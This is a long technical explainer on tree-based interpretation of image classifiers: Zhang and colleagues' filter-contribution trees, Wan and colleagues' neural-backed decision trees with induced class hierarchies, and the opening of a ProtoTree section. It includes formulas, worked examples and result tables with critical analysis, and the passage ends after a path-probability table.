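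$$\frac{1}{|\Omega_v|} \sum_{i \in \Omega_v} \left(\mathbf{w}^T \mathbf{x}_i + b - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \boldsymbol{\alpha} \rVert_1$$

where $\Omega_v$ is the set of photographs below node $v$. The first part is the average squared error of the node's scores, and the second charges $\lambda$ for every filter kept. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a millionth of the square root of the number of photographs. A node with 400 photographs therefore pays twice as much per filter as a node with 100, which favours short explanations near the root.

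For example, two photographs might have gradients (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) over three filters, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Their sum is (1.4, 1.4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 1.98, gives the merged node $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ = (0.707, 0.707, 0). The node drops the third filter because its weight is zero, and keeping it would add a penalty of $\lambda$ without improving anything.

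Suppose a photograph below this node has activations of (2, 1, 0.5). The first filter contributes 2 × 0.707 = 1.414, the second 0.707 and the third nothing, or 67%, 33% and 0% of the total. The merged node's split is a compromise between the 73% to 27% that the first photograph's own gradient would give and the 60% to 40% that the second's would give.

To decide which nodes to merge, the algorithm tries to increase a quantity $E$, whose logarithm is

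$$\log E = \sum_i \left(\log P_i - \log Q_i\right) - \beta |V|$$

The sum runs over the training photographs of the category, and $|V|$ is the number of nodes directly under the root. $P_i$ is the likelihood of photograph $i$ under the current tree, and $Q_i$ is its likelihood under the starting tree. The likelihood compares the score that a tree gives to photograph $i$ with its scores for all training images, including those of other categories:

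$$P_i = \frac{\exp(\gamma\, \hat{y}_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma\, \hat{y}_j)}$$

Here, $\hat{y}_i$ is the score from the best-matching node under the root, $j$ runs over all training images, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. The sum in $\log E$ falls when merging makes birds harder to tell from other images, while each merge reduces the penalty $\beta |V|$.

Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so each merger adds 1 to $\log E$ for removing a node and subtracts the drop in log-likelihood, summed over the photographs. A merger that reduces the log-likelihood by 0.4 raises $\log E$ by 0.6, while one that reduces it by 1.3 lowers $\log E$ by 0.3. At each step, the algorithm divides the change in $\log E$ by the number of photographs in the two nodes and merges the pair with the highest result. It stops when no merger raises $E$, and it never undoes an earlier merger.

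This rule is lenient because it allows the likelihood of a typical photograph to fall to about 37% of its starting value. There are always fewer mergers than photographs, so the total drop in log-likelihood stays below 1 per photograph.

For VGG-16, the merging left an average of 3.8 to 5.0 nodes in the second layer, directly under the root, depending on the dataset. The fifth layer had 26 to 32 nodes and the hundredth had 362 to 430. Between the tenth and fiftieth layers, the count grew by only about four nodes per layer, which suggests a few long chains in which a large group loses one photograph at a time instead of splitting into recognisable subgroups.

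### How an image finds its node

To explain a prediction, someone first runs the image through the CNN to get the score, and then computes the gradient of that score with respect to the top filters. At the root, the method compares this gradient with the weights of each child and moves to the most similar one:

$$\hat{v} = \operatorname{argmax}_{v}\, \cos(\mathbf{g}_i, \mathbf{w}_v)$$

It repeats the comparison at every level until it reaches the level of detail that the reader wants.

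Suppose the root of the small tree above has another child, with weights (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a new photograph has the gradient (0, 0.8, 0.6). The gradient's cosine similarity is 0.57 with the merged node and 0.96 with the other child, so the photograph goes to the other child.

A path through the tree does not translate into a rule such as "if the head filter is strong and the wing filter is weak, then bird", because no node checks whether a filter's activation is above some value. The activations do affect an image's route, because they determine which sums in the upper layers are positive and therefore what the gradient is. But the tree is a hierarchy of explanations and cannot calculate the gradient itself, so placing an image requires the CNN.

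The routing also makes the task easier than that of a surrogate over filter activations, which has to reproduce the network's behaviour from the features alone. Here the method already has the exact gradient for the image and only looks up the closest stored pattern.

Once the image is assigned to a node, each filter's contribution is the node's weight times the filter's activation, $\boldsymbol{\rho}_i = \mathbf{w}_v \circ \mathbf{x}_i$. Each of VGG-16's 512 filters usually contributes little. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, one head filter contributes 2.32% and one feet filter 0.72%. They therefore assign every filter to a body part, either by hand or by choosing the nearest labelled part, and add up the contributions of the filters that share a part. A pie chart shows the results for the head, the torso and other parts. Its slices use absolute values, so a part that lowers the score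 takes up space just like one that raises it.

### How closely the modes match the network

Zhang and colleagues built trees for four kinds of CNN and three datasets. They used the six animals of VOC Part, 30 animal categories from ImageNet's object-detection images, and CUB-200-2011, which has 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species. They treated all 200 species as one category. Each network answered one yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a bird.

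Their main measure, fitness, compares the contribution a node assigns to a filter with the contribution calculated from the image's own gradient. It divides the smaller by the larger, so 1 is a perfect match. In the example above, the node assigns the first filter 1.414, while the first photograph's gradient gives 1.6, so the fitness is 0.88. The second filter gets 0.707 instead of 0.6, a fitness of 0.85. A contribution with the wrong sign counts as zero.

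To evaluate a lower layer, Zhang and colleagues removed everything between the root and that layer, so that an image went straight to the best match among its nodes. The results for VGG-16 on two of the datasets were:

| Model | Nodes, VOC Part | Fitness, VOC Part | Accuracy, VOC Part | Nodes, CUB-200-2011 | Fitness, CUB-200-2011 | Accuracy, CUB-200-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | – | 95.4% | – | – | 96.5% |
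| Tree, layer 2 | 3.8 | 0.22 | 94.2% | 5.0 | 0.21 | 91.5% |
| Tree, layer 5 | 25.7 | 0.30 | 91.0% | 32.0 | 0.26 | 92.2% |
| Tree, layer 10 | 59.0 | 0.36 | 90.1% | 64.0 | 0.28 | 88.3% |
| Tree, layer 50 | 219.5 | 0.53 | 89.8% | 230.0 | 0.33 | 88.6% |
| Tree, layer 100 | 361.5 | 0.67 | 89.4% | 430.0 | 0.37 | 88.9% |
| Tree, leaves | – | 1.00 | 88.2% | – | 1.00 | 85.3% |

Zhang and colleagues say they are mainly interested in the general modes near the root, and these have the poorest fitness. Four or five modes are few enough for a person to study, but the filter contributions they give are mostly far from the network's own. Fitness was similar for the 30 animal categories, at 0.23, and on the birds it was only 0.37 even with 430 modes. The other three networks had higher fitness in the second layer, 0.33 to 0.47, but the match was still poor.

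The leaves score 1.00 by construction, because a leaf's weights are the gradient for its photograph, averaged over positions, and the measure compares them with that same averaged gradient. The leaves would score 1.00 even if the averaging had badly distorted the network's computation.

Accuracy falls as fitness improves and is lowest at the leaves. Fitness is measured on the photographs of the category that the tree was built on, but accuracy also depends on other images, which are given the weights of the photograph with the most similar gradient. Weights that suit one photograph exactly often suit another badly, but a node with many photographs averages out such peculiarities. According to Zhang and colleagues, accuracy drops because the method looks for modes that images of a category share and, unlike classifier training, ignores other images.

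The accuracies also limit the tree's fidelity to the CNN. On the bird images, the CNN is wrong 3.5% of the time and the second layer of the tree 8.5%. Two models answering a yes-or-no question disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Assuming both figures come from the same images, the tree and the CNN agree on between 88% and 95% of them.

The nodes' scores match the network's quite well. In the second layer for VGG-16, they differed by an average of 5.2% to 7.5% of the range of scores. The modes therefore come close to the network's score but attribute it to the wrong filters. This is possible because many combinations of filter weights, together with the constant $b$, can add up to nearly the same score.

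### Why the part errors look small

Zhang and colleagues also tested the contributions of body parts on the bird network, where the tree looks far better. To find the true contribution of the breast, for instance, they erased the activations of all the breast filters and recorded how much the score fell. This intervenes on the network itself, as the masks of Hada and colleagues do. They then subtracted this fall from the tree's estimate of the breast's contribution. For the second layer, the error was 0.028 for the breast, 0.004 for the forehead, 0.013 for the nape and 0.005 for the tail, an average of 0.013. These small errors seem hard to reconcile with a fitness of 0.21 for the same nodes.

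The tree can estimate a part's contribution more accurately than those of its individual filters, partly because each part combines many filters whose errors can cancel. Suppose two breast filters contribute 0.3 and 0.1, but the tree gives them 0.1 and 0.3. Each filter has a fitness of 0.33, but the breast's total is 0.4 either way, so its error is zero. With hundreds of filters and only four parts, many such errors can cancel.

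Errors can also cancel between photographs. The formula averages the difference between the two contributions and takes no absolute value. If the tree overstates the breast by 0.2 on one photograph and understates it by 0.2 on the next, the average error is zero, although the pie chart is wrong for both. (Zhang and colleagues may have used absolute values when they calculated the numbers, but the formula does not contain them.)

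Finally, the formula divides the error by the average score for the whole bird, not by the part's contribution. If the nape contributed 2% of the score, an error of 0.013 would be more than half of that contribution. The part errors therefore show that the tree has no large systematic bias towards one region of the bird, but they are weak evidence that the pie chart for a particular photograph is right.

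### What the method demands of the network

The paper's title refers to interpreting CNNs and its abstract to a pre-trained CNN, but the network must be altered before the method can be applied. The method puts the filter loss on the top convolutional layer, adds another convolutional layer with the same loss, and trains the layers above from scratch. Zhang and colleagues report that an ordinary VGG-16 separates the CUB-200-2011 birds from other images with 98.9% accuracy, while the altered network, which is the one in the table above, reaches 96.5%. Accuracy therefore falls by 2.4 percentage points before a tree is built, and by another 5 points in the tree's second layer.

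Each tree also explains only one category, and each network in the experiments recognized only one category. Telling birds from random pictures is much easier than telling 200 species apart, and an explanation of the easy task may not carry over to the hard one. The 2019 published version of the paper suggests building a separate tree for each category of a larger network. That would be feasible, but a classifier for 200 species would need 200 trees, none of which would directly compare a gull with a tern. Retraining was less harmful for classifiers with several categories. On the six animals of VOC Part, the accuracy of VGG-16 rose from 89.7% to 91.6%, perhaps because filters with a clear meaning make the later stages of training easier.

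The filter loss does not suit residual networks, a widely used design whose skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. This addition mixes the patterns of several filters in one feature map, so a filter no longer has its own map to which the loss could apply. Zhang and colleagues left these networks out of their experiments.

In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang and colleagues list further restrictions. The loss assumes that each image contains a single object, and it works only in high layers. With many categories, each gets only a few filters, and accuracy may drop unless the layer is enlarged. The loss cannot represent textures, so it would discourage a filter that recognises zebras by their stripes, even though stripes are strong evidence of a zebra. The altered networks were also slightly easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the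 pixels.

### What became of the filters

Later work from the same group developed the filters further but did not change the tree. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which again has Quanshi Zhang as corresponding author, criticises the earlier loss because its filters can represent only parts in ball-like areas, a limit that follows from the shape of the templates. It also points out that CNNs usually represent a part with a set of filters rather than a single one.

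Shen and colleagues therefore dropped the templates and divided the filters of a layer into groups $A_1, \dots, A_K$. Their loss is

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_k \frac{S(A_k, A_k)}{S(A_k, \Omega)}$$

In this formula, $\Omega$ is the set of all filters in the layer, and $S(A, B)$ adds up the similarity $s$ of every filter in $A$ with every filter in $B$. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps over the training images, plus one. The loss is low when filters resemble the others in their group and differ from the rest.

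Suppose a layer has two filters for a bird's head and two for the sky. Filters for the same thing have a correlation of 0.9, so $s$ is 1.9, and filters for different things have a correlation of −0.5, so $s$ is 0.5. Each filter has an $s$ of 2 with itself. If the groups are head and sky, each fraction is 7.8 / 9.8 = 0.80 and the loss is −1.59. If each group contains one head filter and one sky filter, each fraction is 5 / 9.8 = 0.51 and the loss is −1.02. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights with the groups fixed and regrouping the filters with a standard clustering method.

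This removes two of the restrictions, because a group can represent a region without a definite shape, such as the sky, and the loss works with skip connections. Shen and colleagues applied the loss to VGG-13 and VGG-16, and to two residual networks and two DenseNets, which have skip connections. Using the loss still requires retraining the network.

They did not build a tree over the new filters. The groups would suit a tree because filters that stand for the same part could share a contribution, much as NeSyFOLD-G treats similar filters as a unit in its rules. But Zhang and colleagues reduced every feature map to one number because it had a single peak, and a filter that responds to the whole sky has no single peak. A tree over such filters would need a different way to summarise them.

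## Class hierarchies built from the final layer's weights

A tree over filters has to reduce hundreds of feature maps to something a person can follow. The final layer already contains a much shorter summary, the weight vector $w_k$ used to compute each class's logit. Two classes with similar vectors get similar logits on most images, so the vectors show which classes the network treats as alike. Wan and colleagues (ICLR 2021) group the classes by these vectors and replace the final layer with the resulting tree, which they call a neural-backed decision tree. The explanation for a photograph is a list of ever narrower groups, such as "animal, mammal, cat", and does not mention filters.

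### From weight vectors to a tree

The method takes a trained network and rescales each class's weight vector in the final layer to length one, so that only its direction matters. It then applies agglomerative clustering, which starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until one is left. The mergers form a tree, called the induced hierarchy.

Suppose a network has four classes and a feature vector with only two entries, so each class vector can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The arrow for cat points at 10 degrees, dog at 30, airplane at 80 and ship at 110. Cat and dog are closest and merge first. Airplane and ship merge next, and the two pairs then join at the root. The tree separates animals from vehicles, although the algorithm was given no information about what the classes are. If the airplane arrow had pointed at 45 degrees, airplane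 would have merged with dog first, and ship would have ended up alone on one side of the root.

Each inner node $i$ then gets a weight vector of its own, the average of the vectors of all classes below it, $L(i)$. The node's score for an image is the product of this average with the feature vector $x$:

$$n_i \cdot x = \Big(\frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k\Big) \cdot x = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} s_k$$

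An inner node's score is therefore the mean of its classes' logits. This uses the original weight vectors; the rescaled ones are used only for clustering. For each image, the tree needs only the logits the network already computes, and the code of Wan and colleagues works directly from those.

### Routing an image

At each inner node, a softmax over the children's scores gives the probability of each branch. The tree uses soft routing and predicts the class of the leaf with the highest path probability.

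For example, a photograph might produce logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog, 2.4 for plane and −1.0 for ship. The animal node's score is the mean of its two logits, 1.5, and the vehicle node's score is 0.7. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.69 for animal and 0.31 for vehicle. Under animal, cat has a probability of 0.73, so its path probability is 0.69 × 0.73 = 0.50. Under vehicle, plane has a probability of 0.97, so its path probability is 0.31 × 0.97 = 0.30.

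| Class | Logit | Probability in the plain network | Path probability in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Plane | 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Ship | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The plain classifier picks plane and the tree picks cat, because the low ship logit pulls the vehicle score below the animal score. If the ship logit were 1.0 and the others stayed the same, plane would also win in the tree, with 0.44 against 0.33. In the plain network, the ship logit has no effect on whether plane beats cat. Using the ship logit can be sensible, since a picture that looks nothing like a ship is a little less likely to show a vehicle, but a clear photograph of a plane may also look nothing like a ship.

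Averaging the logits makes the tree a different classifier from the plain network, and its accuracy depends on how the classes are grouped. If each node's score were instead the logarithm of the sum of $e^{s_k}$ over its classes, every class would have the same probability as in the plain network, and the hierarchy would only change how the probabilities are displayed. In the example, the animal node would get 0.47 and cat would get 0.73 of that, which gives the plain network's probability of 0.34.

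### What averaging costs

Averaging weakens the decisions near the root when the groups are large. Suppose the logit of the correct class is 10 higher than the others, which are all equal. The plain network then gives the correct class a probability close to 1, even with 100 classes. But a node that averages over $m$ classes, including the correct one, leads its sibling by only $10/m$. The node's probability against its sibling is 0.99 for a group of two, 0.88 for a group of five, and 0.55 for a group of fifty.

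The root of a 100-class tree may therefore give its two branches nearly equal probabilities for an image that the network classifies easily. Small differences among the other logits can then make the wrong branch more probable. This happens if the other 49 classes in the correct group average just 0.3 below the classes on the other side.

An experiment by Wan and colleagues is consistent with this calculation. They ran the tree on ResNet18, a fairly small residual network, trained either in the ordinary way or with an additional loss, described below. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes.

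| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Tree, ordinary training | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Tree, hierarchical softmax | 93.97% | 74.09% | 61.12% |
| Tree, extra loss with constant weight | 94.76% | 74.92% | 62.74% |
| Tree, extra loss with growing weight | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |

With ordinary training, the tree loses 0.6 points of accuracy on 10 classes, 14 on 100 and 18.6 on 200. Clustering the weights found groups of similar classes, but the network was not using those groups to make its decisions. Much of the finished tree's accuracy comes from training the network to use them.

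### The tree supervision loss

The additional loss, which Wan and colleagues call the tree supervision loss, applies the usual training objective to the tree's path probabilities as well as to the network's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_t\, \text{CE}(p_{\text{network}}, y) + \omega_t\, \text{CE}(p_{\text{tree}}, y)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$. If the photograph in the example shows a cat, the network's loss is $-\ln 0.34 = 1.07$ and the tree's is $-\ln 0.50 = 0.69$. The path probability is a product, so the tree's loss is a sum, with 0.37 from the choice between animal and vehicle and 0.31 from the choice between cat and dog.

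Ordinary cross-entropy treats all wrong classes alike, so for a photograph of a cat it does not distinguish dog from ship. For the same photograph, the root's part of the tree loss falls when the average animal logit rises relative to the average vehicle logit. Training therefore makes the classes in a group respond together, which the averaging requires.

During training, $\omega_t$ grows steadily from 0 to 0.5 for CIFAR and from 0 to 5 for TinyImageNet and ImageNet, while $\beta_t$ declines. Wan and colleagues found that the tree loss slows learning early on, when the class vectors are still meaningless. With a constant weight instead of this schedule, the CIFAR-100 tree reaches 74.92% accuracy, below the plain network.

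They also compare their loss with hierarchical softmax, an older method that applies a separate cross-entropy at each node. They say it scores lower because their own loss gives more weight to decisions near the root. The formulas do not clearly support this. When an image has one correct class, the logarithm of a product of probabilities is the sum of their logarithms, so both losses add up the same terms along the same path. The losses differ in scale. Their version of hierarchical softmax divides by the number of inner nodes, which is 99 in a binary tree with 100 classes, and they found that it worked best with ten times the weight of their own loss. Its effective weight was therefore still only about a tenth as large, which may account for part of the gap.

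The accurate tree describes a network whose weights have changed, as with NeSyFOLD's retrained filters, so it does not explain a classifier already in use.

### The scores of 2021

On CIFAR-100, the tree built from ResNet18 reached 77.09% accuracy, against 75.92% for the plain network. This was surprising because earlier trees had usually been less accurate than the networks they came from. With WideResNet, a wider and more accurate network, the tree reached 82.97% against 82.09%. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a tree built from EfficientNet was less accurate than the network alone, at 76.60% against 77.23%.

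The results on TinyImageNet are less clear. The main tables of Wan and colleagues give the ResNet18 tree an accuracy of 64.23%, slightly above the plain network's 64.13%, but their appendix gives the tree 63.77%, slightly below the network. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues warn in *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*, the page that accompanies their code, that the accuracy of retrained models may vary by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The tree and the network are therefore about equally accurate here.

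The plain network is also not the fairest comparison, since it never received the additional training. After fine-tuning with the tree loss, the same network can still classify without the tree, by picking the class with the highest logit:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training, no tree | Tree loss, no tree | Tree loss, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% |
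| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% |
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 comes from training with the tree loss, and predicting with the tree adds only about 0.1 points. On TinyImageNet, the tree lowers accuracy by 2.3 points with ResNet18 and 0.8 with WideResNet. The tree loss may be useful even to people who aren't interested in explanations, but using the tree to predict classes brings little or no gain in accuracy.

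Li and colleagues find the near match between tree and network unsurprising, because the tree replaces only the final layer. They argue that replacing only that layer greatly reduces interpretability. The tree explains how the feature vector leads to a class, but not how the network computed that vector from the pixels.

Comparisons with earlier trees depend heavily on the underlying network. Wan and colleagues report beating their strongest competitor on ImageNet, the Network of Experts, by 15 points. That model raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older CNN, from 56.55% to 61.29%, while the tree that Wan and colleagues built on ResNet18 scored 61.26%. The comparison with the Explainable Observer-Classifier better illustrates their progress. That model started from a network with 78.31% accuracy and lost 17.5 points.

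### Induced, WordNet and information-gain hierarchies

The clustering is only one way to arrange the classes. Wan and colleagues also tried WordNet's hierarchy of nouns, a classic decision tree grown by information gain on the network's features, and OC1, an algorithm for oblique trees. All four used ResNet18:

| Hierarchy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
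| WordNet | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
| Information gain | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| OC1 | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |

They attribute WordNet's lower scores to its grouping of things by what they are rather than how they look. WordNet places birds closer to cats than to planes because birds and cats are both animals, but in photographs a bird often has more in common with a plane, since both appear against the sky. A node that averages the logits of bird and cat combines two values that rarely rise together.

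The information-gain result is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues blame overfitting, a known weakness of greedy trees. But the scores in this row are identical to those they give elsewhere for an ordinary decision tree on ResNet18's features, so the row seems to differ from the first in its node tests and training as well as its hierarchy. OC1's collapse may be due to the algorithm, since Hada and colleagues' oblique trees scored only about one point below their network, though with 16 classes instead of 100. The comparison also lacks a random hierarchy, which would show how much the choice of groups matters once the network has been trained to fit them. The published code can generate one.

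*HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) uses a class hierarchy built from the final layer's weights to train networks with the forward-forward algorithm, which gives each layer its own objective instead of sending error signals back from the output. The first layers of such a network are poor at separating 100 classes at once, so the method trains them to tell broad groups apart and gives deeper layers finer groups, down to single classes. Used alone, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.65% to 61.61% but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 88.80% to 88.20%.

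Yao and colleagues then compared three sources of groups on CIFAR-100, using the full version of their system. WordNet gave 71.01%, the induced hierarchy 70.76%, and a clustering of word vectors for the class names 69.59%. The differences are small, and the system's reported average over five runs is 70.09%, so the 0.25-point gap between WordNet and the induced hierarchy is not enough to show which is better. Their groups only set targets for the intermediate layers, whereas every decision in a neural-backed tree depends on an average over a group. This may be why the choice of hierarchy affected Wan and colleagues' results more.

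### How firmly the weights fix the tree

An induced hierarchy depends on the network that supplied the weights. For CIFAR-10, Wan and colleagues show the trees from a WideResNet with 97.62% accuracy and a much smaller ResNet10 with 93.64%. The WideResNet's tree separates all animals from all vehicles, but ResNet10's puts airplane, cat and frog in one group. They believe that more accurate networks have more sensible weights, and conclude that accuracy and interpretability can improve together. Two networks are weak evidence for this, especially since they differ in size as well as accuracy.

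A hierarchy built by clustering the final layer's class vectors may not reflect similarity between classes if the network was trained for long enough. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, as training continues, these vectors approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. In that limit, with ten classes, every pair would have a cosine similarity of −1/9. Cat would be no closer to dog than to ship, and because all pairs would be tied, the clustering would have no basis for grouping some classes before others.

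Real networks may not reach this state. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), ordinary cross-entropy training can drive the loss towards zero without full collapse, because the network can enlarge its features while shrinking the final layer's weights. Some differences between the class vectors would then remain for the clustering to use. But a tree diagram looks the same whether cat and dog are much closer than any other pair or only slightly closer, so a reader cannot tell a robust group from an accidental one. Plotting the distance at which each merger happened would help.

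The clustering also joins exactly two groups at a time. If three classes are about equally similar, it still has to join two of them first, which creates a node that means very little. The project page *Neural-Backed Decision Trees (NBDTs)* lists these forced binary splits as a limitation of the method.

Li and colleagues observed a related instability in their small trees for CIFAR-10, which learned the classes of their leaves during training instead of taking them from a final layer. One random initialisation produced a hierarchy that partly matched everyday categories. Another produced no recognisable group at any inner node and had lower accuracy. When training chose the structure of a more flexible kind of tree, the tree often degenerated into a single branch, which is an ordinary flat classifier. This had the highest accuracy of all, so dividing the decision into steps did not improve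 accuracy, at least on ten classes.

The induced hierarchy seems to work better when it is built from fully trained weights. Wan and colleagues tried building it during training and updating it every 10 or 20 epochs. These trees reached between 74.97% and 76.04% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.09% for a tree built from a fully trained network. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) examines groups of classes directly by averaging their rows of the final layer's weights into superclass vectors, as the tree does for its inner nodes, and applying measures of neural collapse to them.

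### The path shown and the path taken

For a photograph of a cat, the program on Wan and colleagues' code page prints "animal (99.47%), chordate (99.20%), carnivore (99.42%), cat (99.86%)". Under soft routing, this is the path to the most probable leaf, not a record of four decisions in a row. The tree calculates the probabilities of all leaves before it picks one.

When hard and soft routing disagree, the displayed path can differ from the one a reader would follow from the root. In the four-class tree, logits of 1.6 for cat, 1.4 for dog, 2.4 for plane and −0.4 for ship give animal a probability of 0.62 at the root, so hard routing leads to cat. But the path probability is 0.36 for plane and 0.34 for cat, so soft routing picks plane and the displayed path is "vehicle (38%), plane (94%)".

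The path is also an incomplete reason for the answer. Plane won partly because the animal probability was split between two similar classes, and neither of those classes appears on the path. Hard routing avoids both problems, usually at some cost in accuracy:

| Network | Routing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Hard | 94.50% | 74.29% | 61.60% |
| ResNet18 | Soft | 94.82% | 77.09% | 63.77% |
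| WideResNet | Hard | 97.55% | 82.21% | 64.39% |
| WideResNet | Soft | 97.55% | 82.97% | 67.72% |

The accuracy gap between soft and hard routing for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 is 2.8 points, so the two must disagree on at least 2.8% of the test images. The true share is probably higher, because hard routing will get some images right that soft routing gets wrong. On ImageNet, the code page lists 74.79% for hard routing and 75.13% for soft, using a model that falls short of the paper's 76.60%.

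Wan and colleagues found that hard routing was more accurate on CIFAR-100 when the network was trained with the tree loss for soft routing (74.29%) than with hierarchical softmax (73.23%), which trains for hard routing with a separate loss at each node. A user who needs the path to be the actual decision process can therefore train the soft tree and switch to hard routing afterwards. With WideResNet, this switch lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 points on TinyImageNet.

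### Class hierarchies in 2025 and 2026

Some later methods extend the idea to other parts of a network or to other tasks. Li and colleagues describe a method that uses layers below the final one. It averages each class's features at several layers, clusters these averages into a tree for each layer, and then trains a second network to follow the same sequence of groupings. This addresses part of their complaint that the explanation starts too late in the network, though the features at each layer still have no names. SegNBDT applies neural-backed trees to segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.

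Recent work on hierarchical classification often focuses more on how bad mistakes are than on explaining decisions. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) points out that ordinary accuracy counts every mistake equally, although a jaguar is closer to a house cat than to a dog. The similarity holds even if the classifier has no "feline" class.

Two models with the same species accuracy can differ in how far off their mistakes are. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two models that identify diatoms, which are microscopic algae with glass-like shells. The hierarchical model predicts class, order, family, genus and species, while the flat model predicts only species. On 219 test images, both got 152 species right and 67 wrong. The hierarchical model placed 62 of its 67 mistakes in the correct genus, compared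 with 45 for the flat model. Only the class, the broadest group, was right in 2 of the hierarchical model's mistakes and 15 of the flat model's. The test set is small, but a difference of 17 out of 67 is unlikely to be chance.

*H²EDL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for images of skin lesions, where mistaking one kind of mole for another and calling a melanoma harmless both count as one error but have very different consequences for the patient. In its experiments, a coarse decision determines the number of errors, and none of the methods improves that decision, so a hierarchy can change only the kind of error. Wan and colleagues, by contrast, attribute their gains to a much better ability to tell broad groups such as animals and vehicles apart. Both may be right, since animals and vehicles are easier to separate than harmless and dangerous moles.

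These models use an established taxonomy instead of clustering weights. The drawback that Wan and colleagues saw in WordNet is smaller in biology. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) notes that biological groups are based partly on shared body features, so features of an order or class can also help to identify a family or species. Like the diatom study, it uses a hierarchy so that a wrong answer is at least close to the right one. However, Li and colleagues observe that networks that use a hierarchy only in their loss or in additional outputs contribute little to interpretability, because they have no branches for an image to follow.

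An induced hierarchy would be a poor measure of how serious a mistake is. If a network's weights place bird next to plane, classifying a bird as a plane counts as a minor error. A network that often confuses melanomas with harmless moles may well place both under one node, so its most dangerous error would count as its mildest. A medical taxonomy separates the two regardless of how similar the network's weights for them are.

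## Trees whose nodes look for image patches

ProtoTree, the prototype tree of Nauta and colleagues, tests parts of the photograph, whereas a path through a class hierarchy lists groups of classes without showing which part of the photograph led to them. Each node holds one prototype, which readers see as a patch of a training photograph, such as a bird's red chest. In one published example, an image reaches the leaf for the Scarlet Tanager because it has a red chest and a black wing and lacks a black stripe near the eye. These descriptions come from the paper's caption, since the tree contains only the patches.

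### ProtoPNet and its long explanations

ProtoTree builds on ProtoPNet, a 2019 network that also compares image patches with learned prototypes. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011. It finds the best match for every prototype in the image, multiplies each match's score by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class. All 2,000 matches can affect a prediction, but the explanation shows only the strongest few because 2,000 are too many to read.

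This shortcut can mislead, as Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) show in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* with an invented network that tells royal penguins from emperor penguins. One photograph matches the "royal beak" prototype with a strength of 8 and no other prototype above 3. The network predicts a royal penguin, by 115 points to 47, and the explanation is the royal beak. Another photograph matches the royal beak just as strongly, but it also matches the emperor's beak (6) and yellow neck patch (7). The network now predicts an emperor penguin, by 137 points to 115, but the explanation is the same because the royal beak is still the strongest match.

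In a hard decision tree, two images that give the same results on every test along a path reach the same leaf and get the same class. Nauta and colleagues kept ProtoPNet's prototypes but replaced its weighted sum with a tree in which all classes share the prototypes.

### How a photograph moves through the tree

ProtoTree passes the image through the convolutional layers of ResNet50, a residual network, which produce a grid of seven by seven positions. An extra layer reduces each position to a vector of 256 numbers between 0 and 1. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The node measures the Euclidean distance between its prototype $p_n$ and each of the 49 vectors, and keeps only the smallest distance. The probability of the right branch is

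$$p_{\text{right}} = \exp\left(-\min_{\tilde z} \lVert \tilde z - p_n \rVert\right)$$

where $\tilde z$ runs over the 49 vectors, and the left branch gets the rest. An exact match sends the whole image to the right. A distance of 0.2 gives 0.82 to the right and 0.18 to the left, while a distance of 1.5 gives 0.22 and 0.78. The branches are equally likely at a distance of ln 2, or 0.693, so a hard version of the tree treats a prototype as present below 0.693 and as absent above it.

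This test is strict. Two vectors of 256 numbers between 0 and 1 can be up to 16 apart, but a patch that differs from the prototype by only 0.05 in every entry is at a distance of 0.8, so it counts as absent.

Suppose a tree has three nodes. The root tests for a red chest, its right child for a stripe near the eye and its left child for a long bill. In a photograph, the nearest patches are at distances of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.5. The four leaves then get these path probabilities:

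| Leaf | Calculation | Path probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red chest, stripe | 0.82 × 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Red chest, no stripe | 0.82 × 0.78 | 0.64 |
| No red chest, long bill | 0.18 × 0.61 | 0.11 |
| No red chest, no long bill | 0.18 × 0.39 | 0.07 |

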